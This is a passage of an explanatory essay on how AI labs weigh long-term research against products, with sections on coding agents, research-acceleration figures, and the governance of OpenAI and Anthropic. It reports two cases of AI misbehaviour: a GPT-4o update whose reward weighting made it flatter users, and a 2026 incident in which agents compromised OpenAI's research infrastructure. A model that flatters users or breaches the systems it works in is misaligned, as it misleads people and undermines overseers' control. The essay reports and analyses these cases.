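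Meta's recovery was expensive. The company expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $72.2 billion the year before. It repeatedly laid off staff in the rest of the company, partly to offset the cost of AI. In June, after Meta cut 8,000 jobs, Zuckerberg admitted to mistakes in the overhaul, according to International Business Times UK's *After Axing 8,000 Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'* (2026). Meta had also considered shrinking some teams by up to 60 percent and giving their work to AI. It cancelled a second round of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had hoped, according to Stan's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026).

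TBD Lab had trouble keeping people too. Ruoming Pang, a former Apple executive, left for OpenAI after seven months. Andrew Tulloch, another senior researcher, waited until Meta had launched Muse and then left (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). A launch is a natural time to leave, so a laboratory that organises its work around launches may lose people just when it needs to begin slower work.

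### Microsoft's choice of models

Microsoft also has separate model and product groups, but its product groups can use models from other companies. It invested in OpenAI in 2019 and built its assistant, Copilot, on OpenAI's models. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, to lead a new organisation, Microsoft AI. He took charge of Copilot and other consumer AI and reported to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, according to Sina's *DeepMind联合创始人加盟微软* (2026), a Chinese repost of the news. In November 2025 Suleyman announced a superintelligence team within Microsoft AI to develop the company's own advanced models.

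By then the product side had begun to look elsewhere for models. The Information's *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella* reports that in the summer of 2025 customers complained that Copilot was buggy and not good enough at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, then a president at Microsoft, proposed to Nadella that the company pay Anthropic for its models. "At the time, that was heresy," Lamanna said later. *Microsoft’s Copilot evolving to ‘a Costco of AI’* (Parekh, 2026) explains that software now sends each Copilot task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft AI.

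This makes Copilot less dependent on any one laboratory, including Microsoft's own. It can also help long-term research, because Microsoft's researchers can spend years on a new method while customers use another company's model. Meta had no such alternative when Llama 4 disappointed. But Microsoft's model group has to compete for every task with two of the world's best laboratories. If Microsoft judges the group by how many tasks it wins, its researchers will have a strong reason to copy what already works elsewhere.

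Microsoft has reorganised its products about as readily as Meta. By June 2026 Jacob Andreou, who had joined only about a year earlier, was running Copilot, merging its consumer and business teams and overseeing 11,000 people, according to Constantin (2026) in *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot*. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership* that in October the executive in charge of Office announced he was leaving, and his senior staff moved to Lamanna and Andreou.

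### Who decides when the groups disagree

In both companies the chief executive settled the important disputes, but people won his support in different ways. Lamanna had unhappy customers and another supplier whose models Microsoft could compare with OpenAI's. When Wang argued with Cox and Bosworth, he had no product results, but he had Zuckerberg's confidence and an office in the same secure area. Microsoft's approach is safer for deciding which model works better today, because the company can soon see a wrong choice and reverse it. It is much less useful for a project like LeCun's, which has no customers and nothing to compare for years.

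LeCun's scientific reputation did not protect his research at Meta. He had founded the laboratory and won his field's highest award, but his work became a lower priority once Zuckerberg decided the company urgently needed better language models. Other executives could not easily restrain Wang either. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told him privately several times in late 2025 that a failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", but the spending went ahead.

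Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta and controls 61 percent of the votes, so shareholders can't overrule him either. He can therefore support very long-term research. FAIR published freely for more than a decade under him, and he spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual worlds that few people visited. He can also end a long project as soon as he changes his mind, and FAIR had no reserved budget or written commitment that would have made him wait.

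## Using one general model for both research and products

At Meta and Microsoft, research has to pass from one group to another before it reaches users. OpenAI and Anthropic have less of this problem because they mainly sell access to the same general models that their researchers are trying to improve. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* that "the model is the product and the product is the model".

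If he is right, research and product work should conflict less. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, each hour of product work leaves one less hour for research. But an hour researchers spend improving a shared model's reasoning counts as both, so a company that rewards only product results will still get some research.

Sharing one model helps only with work that goes into that model, so a project that needs a different kind of model gains nothing. The company also still has to choose what the shared model should learn next and how to divide its chips between training and customers.

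### How a release can lead to a better model

The argument for a single model is that each release helps a company build the next one. The released model brings in revenue, which pays for the chips that train its successor. Staff also see how people use the model, find faults and change the training to correct them. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel. He calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in 2026.

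Each step needs something that a company may not have.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Release | Customers want the abilities that researchers are improving, and the model is safe enough to sell |
| Revenue | Sales cover the cost of serving customers and leave money for training |
| Usage data | Users let the company study their work, and that work resembles what the next model should do |
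| Finding faults | Someone can recognise a bad result, even if the user liked it |
| Better training | Staff can correct the fault without causing another |
| Next model | Customers leave enough chips free, and the correction helps with more than one product |

Usage data are often less informative than they look. *AI agents are here for real this time* (Axios, 2026) reports on a study of people who used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which 25.6 percent had given it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. OpenAI used a model to estimate the hours and sampled only individual users who had agreed to let the company train on their requests. The requests also don't show whether Codex completed the tasks.

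### Coding agents as a product and a research tool

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing files, running programs and checking the results. Software suits this loop because a broken program often crashes or fails a test, which makes faults relatively easy to find. AI researchers also write a great deal of code, so a laboratory can find many of the agent's faults when its own researchers use it, and a better agent speeds up their work on the next model.

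Claude Code began as a side project while Cherny was working in an experimental division of Anthropic. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports that he compared the division to Bell Labs, the telephone company laboratory where the transistor was invented. In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, he said he gave the tool to his team about two days after building the first prototype. Foxxe Labs' *The Accidental Revolution* reports that when Anthropic offered a version to its staff in November 2024, 20 percent of the engineers used it on the first day and 50 percent by the fifth. Those percentages come from a secondary account, but Cherny's recollection broadly supports them. He told Bloomberg that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had asked whether he was forcing engineers to use the tool.

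Anthropic then had to decide whether to sell Claude Code. Foxxe Labs describes an internal debate in which one side wanted to keep the tool private because it gave Anthropic's engineers an advantage. The other side argued that the company would learn more about its models' abilities and safety by watching real users. Anthropic released it in February 2025. Selling a product that is also a research tool helps competitors do research too. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 Microsoft's main engineering teams had widely adopted Claude Code, even though Microsoft sells a rival tool.

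Cherny attributed the tool's success to "product overhang", meaning that the model could already do the work but nobody had built a product around it. Anthropic discovered this because an employee in an experimental group had time to try things that no customer had requested. A company that uses one model for everything therefore still needs to give some employees time to explore.

OpenAI, by contrast, released Codex to the public before most of its own employees relied on it. For the first few months after the release, they still mostly used ChatGPT for their work, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). By mid-2026, Codex produced 99.8 percent of the text tokens that employees generated each week, NeuronFeed reported. That share somewhat exaggerates the change, since an agent working for hours produces far more text than a chatbot answering a question, but legal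 and recruiting staff had also switched to Codex.

### What OpenAI measured in 2026

The most detailed public evidence that coding agents speed up research comes from two reports that OpenAI published in autumn 2026. For the September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier examined tasks that researchers had given to agents, estimated how long a person would have taken, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

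In November OpenAI published newer figures under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates and the October spending, and the March spending figure comes from the investor Tunguz.

| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours, without help | 23% | 46% |
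| Success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Median daily spending on agents per researcher | $14 | $2,400 |

Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Problems in a training run usually show up in a few well-known measurements. Code for serving models has to be fast and fit into a large existing system, which probably makes it harder.

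OpenAI acknowledged that the mix of tasks had changed since March, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. That alone could raise the success rate a lot. If a team gave its agents only serving-code tasks, 25 percent of which succeeded, and then replaced 39 percent of those tasks with checks on training runs, its overall success rate would rise to 46 percent even though the agents were no better than before. Some of OpenAI's improvement probably came from the models themselves, which improved a great deal over those months, but the published figures do not separate the two causes.

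The spending figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, not its own costs. At $2,400 a day, a researcher who works 250 days a year uses $600,000 worth of agent time, and the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. If OpenAI is short of chips, these amounts are roughly the revenue it gives up by letting its own staff use the agents. Coding agents reduce one conflict between research and products but add to another, because researchers now compete with customers for finished models as well as for chips to train new ones.

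Agents were also much less reliable than a 46 percent success rate on half-day tasks may suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, asked how long a task could be if agents had to succeed 80 percent of the time. One extrapolation from standard tests gave 26.7 hours. He calculated that this was 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's internal data, which was therefore about 12 minutes. Standard tests use tasks that a computer can mark, while a researcher's request may be vague or depend on things the agent has not seen.

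A tool that often fails can still save time if checking its work is quick. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them on average than at any time since records began in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its supply of compute had also grown. Attendance fell at sessions that several teams had held to help colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

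Anthropic has released less, but outsiders have examined its research. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed internal performance data and surveys and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration.

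The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. The acceleration is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It concerns problems with clear answers rather than the open-ended search for a new way to learn.

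### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can collect a lot of data from users and still draw the wrong conclusions from it. Between May 2024 and the spring of 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It began releasing another on April 24, 2025. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

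OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, the company scores them using a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory of users, and used more recent data. Each change looked useful when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery under control.

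A change in weights can do this. Suppose, for example, that the company scores an honest answer and a flattering one from 0 to 1 on both its main signal and users' approval, then trains the model on a weighted average of the two scores.

| Answer | Main signal | Users' approval | Score with 60% weight on the main signal | Score with 40% weight on the main signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
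| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Training now favours the flattering answer, though neither answer has changed. If the company then checks the new model by asking users which version they prefer, users will again choose the more flattering one. The check repeats the error in the training because both rely on users' approval.

The new model generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares their reactions, the small number of people who tried the model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery specifically. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable results, despite the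 testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company's researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the pre-release checks. Using the same model for research and products makes it easier to pass on improvements through training, but someone still has to warn the people who decide on a launch about the risks researchers find.

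By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first explanation, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI then said that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, could now block a release even if A/B test results were good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try certain updates early. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' feedback, and to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

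Learning from use worked very well in one sense, since the public found a fault within three days that the company's tests had missed. But this update was an extreme case. GPT-4o's milder tendency to flatter had taken about a year to become a crisis, and users who enjoy a model's agreement are unlikely to report it as a fault. Coding agents are less prone to this problem because a customer who likes a program will still notice if it doesn't run.

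### When the shared tool fails inside the laboratory

A company that uses its own models for research also exposes that research to the models' faults. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release while it strengthened its controls.

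In August OpenAI restricted research on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, because early evidence suggested it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but increases for other models offset about 85 percent of that reduction. Companies rarely disclose such shifts. Other projects evidently had unmet demand for compute, although OpenAI did not say whether any of it came from long-horizon research.

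OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued for going more slowly. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, quotes his view that no laboratory has solved alignment (making agents pursue what people intend) and monitoring (checking what agents are doing) well enough to keep growing its models "at maximum speed for much longer". If he is right, faster research by agents will increasingly have to wait for people to make the agents safer.

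### Do shared models make every laboratory use the same methods?

Tworek's complaint that the large laboratories are all improving the same technology is also an objection to shared models. According to The Decoder, he said the industry had committed to the transformer about six years earlier and had been scaling it up ever since.

A single shared model gives companies more reason to keep improving their existing design instead of developing a new one. Every improvement to the existing design immediately helps all of a company's products, while a new design has to match years of accumulated improvements before it helps any. The existing design also has all the users, so it is the only one whose faults the company learns about from use. In March's terms, exploitation produces quicker lessons as well as the money and tools for more exploitation.

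Supporters of the existing methods reply that these still work extremely well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a base model predicts text, where lower is better. The loss has continued to fall at both companies. A laboratory that abandoned language models in 2024 for an untested alternative would have missed two years of very large gains.

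These gains are a good reason to keep most researchers on language models, but they are weaker evidence that the alternatives should get none. Pretraining loss is measured before anyone uses the model, so it cannot show whether the model could later learn from its failures, which is the ability Tworek wants. A method can also improve for years and still have a limit. According to The Decoder, a growing number of researchers think language models are a dead end and want new designs.

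A choice that makes sense for each company may still be bad for the field. Suppose the usual method has a 70 percent chance of leading to AGI, an alternative has a 20 percent chance, and the two would succeed or fail independently. No company wants to trade a 70 percent chance for a 20 percent one. But if five companies all use the usual method, the chance that any of them succeeds is still 70 percent. If one of them switches, it rises to 76 percent. The company that switches takes most of the risk, while its rivals can copy the method if it works.

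### Would automated research leave more time for long projects?

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. If agents do more of the routine work, people could spend more time on uncertain ideas or improve products faster, or the company could employ fewer people.

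The best evidence for the hopeful answer is a survey of 132 engineers and researchers by Anthropic (2025). Respondents estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, including exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to a problem. Researchers will probably try more long-shot ideas if testing one takes an afternoon instead of a month.

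But the 27 percent also included documentation, charts and small repairs, and Anthropic could not tell how people used the time they saved. Anthropic also acknowledged that self-reported gains are unreliable, because METR had found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026) later criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

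Product work has benefited at least as visibly as research. Cherny's team built Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who don't program, in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. There is no comparable public example of agents shortening a five-year research project to two years, and one would take years to appear.

Long research projects also involve more of the work that agents do badly. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into phases, from deciding what to study to communicating the results, and found that high-level planning was still a tiny part of that work. Researchers it interviewed complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They said that the ideas they examined behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so this may be changing quickly.

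The earlier discounting example can show what happens if agents speed up only part of a project. Research with an average payoff of 2.5 after five years is worth 0.82 today at a yearly discount rate of 25 percent, which is less than a product improvement worth 1. If agents make half of the research ten times faster and leave the rest unchanged, the project takes 2.5 + 0.25 = 2.75 years. Its value today rises to

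2.5 / 1.25^2.75 = 1.35

The research is now the better choice, unless agents also make the product team more productive. If the same people and chips can deliver product improvements worth 1.5 instead of 1, the company will still choose the product. Automation therefore helps long projects only if it shortens them enough to outweigh the extra product work the company could do instead.

Checking agents' work may take up some of the time they save. In October 2026 OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can find such an error by reading a proof or having a computer check it. When an agent proposes a new training method, researchers may have to use scarce compute to test it.

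In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. A manager who takes such answers literally may hire fewer people instead of giving current staff longer projects.

The public figures don't divide research by when the company expects to use it. A rise in the number of experiments could mean that people are testing more radical ideas or that they are tuning the next release more finely. OpenAI reports success rates only for tasks that would take a human up to eight hours, while a new learning method may take thousands. Anthropic's measure of AI-led research, which rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, weights tasks by how long they would take a human and relies partly on ratings by Claude. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development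 inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how the company divides its compute. This breakdown would be most useful if it separated work on the next model from research that has no release date.

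## Charters, ownership rules and contracts that limit commercial pressure

A legal commitment might let outsiders stop a company from giving less compute to long research projects, whereas published figures could only show them that it was happening. To protect a long-term aim, the commitment has to state the aim clearly enough for people to recognise a breach, someone must have the power to enforce it, and it must be hard for the company to change. OpenAI's promise of compute to its Superalignment team was weak in all three respects.

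OpenAI and Anthropic have gone much further by giving full or partial control to people whose job is to put a public purpose ahead of profit. DeepMind's founders wanted a similar arrangement, but Google never agreed. The purpose at OpenAI and Anthropic is AI that benefits humanity, not long-term research as such. Long-term research benefits only if the arrangement helps leaders resist investors who want quicker returns, and if those leaders want to use that freedom for research.

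### OpenAI's nonprofit, charter and profit cap

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A nonprofit has no shareholders to demand profits, and state attorneys general can act if it misuses its assets. But OpenAI's aim was so broad that almost any AI research would have served it.

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI first. Keeping this promise would require OpenAI to stop competing when winning would be most valuable. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival met these conditions, so leaders who were reluctant to stop could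 easily find a reason to continue.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, because donations could not pay for the compute it wanted. It limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If the stake earned $5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion, but if it earned $500 million, the investor would keep all of it.

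The cap dealt with who would own the enormous profits that AGI might bring. It did much less to reduce ordinary commercial pressure, because investors still had a strong reason to push for returns of up to 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board, which could dismiss the chief executive, was a stronger protection. Investors and employees had also signed agreements that the charter came before their financial interests.

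### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

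OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but it could not make anyone stay and work for his successor. Staff wanted him back partly because many trusted him and the board gave them very little explanation for its decision. They also owned stakes in the company and expected to sell some of them soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put those stakes at risk, and staff defended them even though they had agreed in writing that the charter came first.

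It is unclear how a better-prepared board would have fared. If the directors had published detailed evidence and had a respected successor ready, some employees might have accepted the decision. But Microsoft could still have offered jobs and chips to the rest.

### The foundation that controls OpenAI now

OpenAI later planned to remove the profit cap, which had made it harder to raise money, and to end the nonprofit's control. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it decided to leave the nonprofit in control. That October it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. Investors now hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, and Microsoft held about 27 percent.

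The Foundation appoints every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions about safety. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that much has changed. He told Gioino that the Foundation's directors were no more constrained than the 2023 board, and that Altman had chosen the current ones. Nearly all of them also sit on the company's board, so they mostly supervise themselves. Fried does not expect them to do anything drastic soon, but he is more concerned about their successors because the arrangement has to work for decades.

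Critics noticed that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried considers this fairly unimportant because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety. The attorneys general are probably OpenAI's most effective enforcers, because Altman can't replace them and they don't depend on his staff. Their influence in 2025 is the best evidence that the original nonprofit structure mattered, since an ordinary company could have reorganised without asking them. But they are concerned with safety and charitable assets, and would have no obvious reason to intervene if OpenAI cancelled its work on new learning methods.

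The public benefit status adds little to this. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a fairly large holding can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. Courts accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in it. Since 2020, a company has been able to give up the status with a simple majority of shareholder votes, unless its own rules require more.

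Elon Musk, a donor to OpenAI, went to court to enforce its original purpose. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he provided $38 million in OpenAI's first years and accused Altman of turning to moneymaking behind his back. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Greg Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company (Ruwitch, 2026). OpenAI and Microsoft might also have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion.

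In May 2026 an advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The judge accepted the verdict and told Musk's lawyer that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, which will make an appeal difficult (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. The jury never considered whether the company had unlawfully enriched itself through the nonprofit (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026). The case therefore leaves open whether OpenAI broke its early commitments, but a donor who waits years to object may lose the chance to have a court decide.

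The verdict removed an obstacle to selling shares to the public. In June, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for an offering while it was still "technically under the control of a nonprofit" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). It said at the time that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that Altman postponed the offering in September, citing AI safety.

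EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that by December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 and had cut its target for a private fundraising round from $30 billion to $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Altman's concern about safety may be sincere, but weak demand would also be a reason to wait. Fried has suggested that if the Foundation's powers made it hard to sell shares at a good price, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement. This worry is reasonable because the need for money led OpenAI to change its structure in 2019 and 2025.

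### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement, which said the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI chose instead to license its technology to Microsoft, but only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and after that Microsoft would have no commercial rights to the new systems.

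The AGI clause in Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models was meant to prevent one corporation from controlling the most powerful systems, and it gave the two companies opposing interests. OpenAI could exclude its future models from the licence by declaring AGI, or threaten to do so in negotiations. The threat was more useful to OpenAI than a declaration, which would have antagonised the company that supplied most of its computing power. Microsoft had reason to dispute any declaration and to develop its own models in case it lost access.

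The AGI clause also gave Microsoft less reason to pay for long-term research. If Microsoft thought there was a 10 percent chance each year that OpenAI would declare AGI, the chance that its licence would still cover the newest models after five years would be 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. A breakthrough would make the declaration more likely, so Microsoft stood to gain more from steady improvements to existing models than from research that might reach AGI.

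The charter's definition of AGI was too vague to settle a dispute worth so much money. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had privately agreed on a financial measure, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. This measure was easier to check, and it made an early declaration unlikely because OpenAI was losing money. But a scientific breakthrough would not count as AGI until OpenAI could make that much profit from it.

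Ticong (2025) reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* that Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the clause in October 2025, adding independent verification of AGI and extending Microsoft's rights. They removed the clause on April 27, 2026. OpenAI (2026) emphasised flexibility and long-term clarity in its announcement.

| Terms | Who would decide that OpenAI had reached AGI | Microsoft's rights to models after AGI |
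|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI's board | None |
| From October 2025 | A panel of independent experts would check OpenAI's claim | Continue until 2032 |
| From April 2026 | No decision needed | A non-exclusive licence until 2032 |

Under the 2026 terms, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider and pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft no longer has a reason to fear successful research at OpenAI, which is better for anyone who wants that research to continue, but the limit on commercial use of AGI is gone.

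A contract of this kind is hard to change only as long as one party wants to keep it. Microsoft wanted secure rights, and OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure and wanted to use other clouds, so they could trade the clause away. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the public's benefit, but the public had no say because it was not a party to the contract.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

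Anthropic could design its structure while it had little at stake. It is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In 2023 it announced a second protection, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, made up of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees would elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority of the board.

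The trust gained a majority of the board in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found that Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May and that his seat was still empty in early October. This left the trust's directors in three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by choosing a new director, but it waited more than four months, which suggests that the trustees did not expect a serious disagreement with management.

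Anthropic added classes of shares before it went public in November 2026. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who has which powers.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
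| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors whom the trust does not elect | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Together, the trust and the founders choose the entire board. Anthropic warns people who buy Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". These investors cannot replace the directors to get a product out sooner, though they can sell their shares.

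In its filing, Anthropic justified the founders' votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, 2026). Their control depends very little on how much of the company they own. Each of the seven has about 240 million shares, and together they own roughly 10 percent of the company, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings and would keep the same votes afterwards.

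Like Zuckerberg at Meta, the founders can outvote all the other shareholders, but only if most of the founders agree. If they can't, their votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. Their special share disappears if the number of the seven founders still in the founders' company stays below three for 90 days, and the trust would then be much more important.

### Doubts about the trust

Critics have questioned the trust's power since well before the stock-market listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or change the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the lawyers who helped design the trust, describe this power in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a failsafe that a large majority of shareholders can use. Anthropic has said the required majority would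 rise as the trust gained power.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined an older version of the company's founding document and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers while the trust's special shares existed. Both readings may be correct. Loops also found nothing in the newer certificate that would let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the rule must be in the trust's own agreement, which was still private in October. Without that agreement, outsiders can't work out how hard it would be to remove the trust.

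Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Fried preferred Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's because a large majority of investors could remove trustees who went too far. If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can now remove them are largely the people the trust is supposed to oversee. The arrangement might still protect Anthropic's purpose against outside shareholders, but it would do little if the founders began to put sales first.

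Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its membership in October supports him. Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. According to Lichtenberg, the four trustees that month were the head of a health charity, the head of a security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may well have good judgment about risk and institutions, but they would struggle to tell whether managers had cancelled a research programme because it was failing or because it gave the company nothing to sell, and even AI researchers disagree about such cases.

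The trust's formal role is also limited. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They receive advance notice of some major steps, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which gives the directors they appointed time to object. The trustees' public record consists mostly of appointments, so nobody outside the company knows how those directors would behave in a conflict.

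### Can a formal controller be overpowered?

The main objection to all these arrangements, drawn from what happened at OpenAI in 2023, is that a board can hold every vote and still lose if the company can't operate without people who oppose it. In the Harvard Law Review, *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* credits Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and "an irreplaceable labor force" with bringing Altman back.

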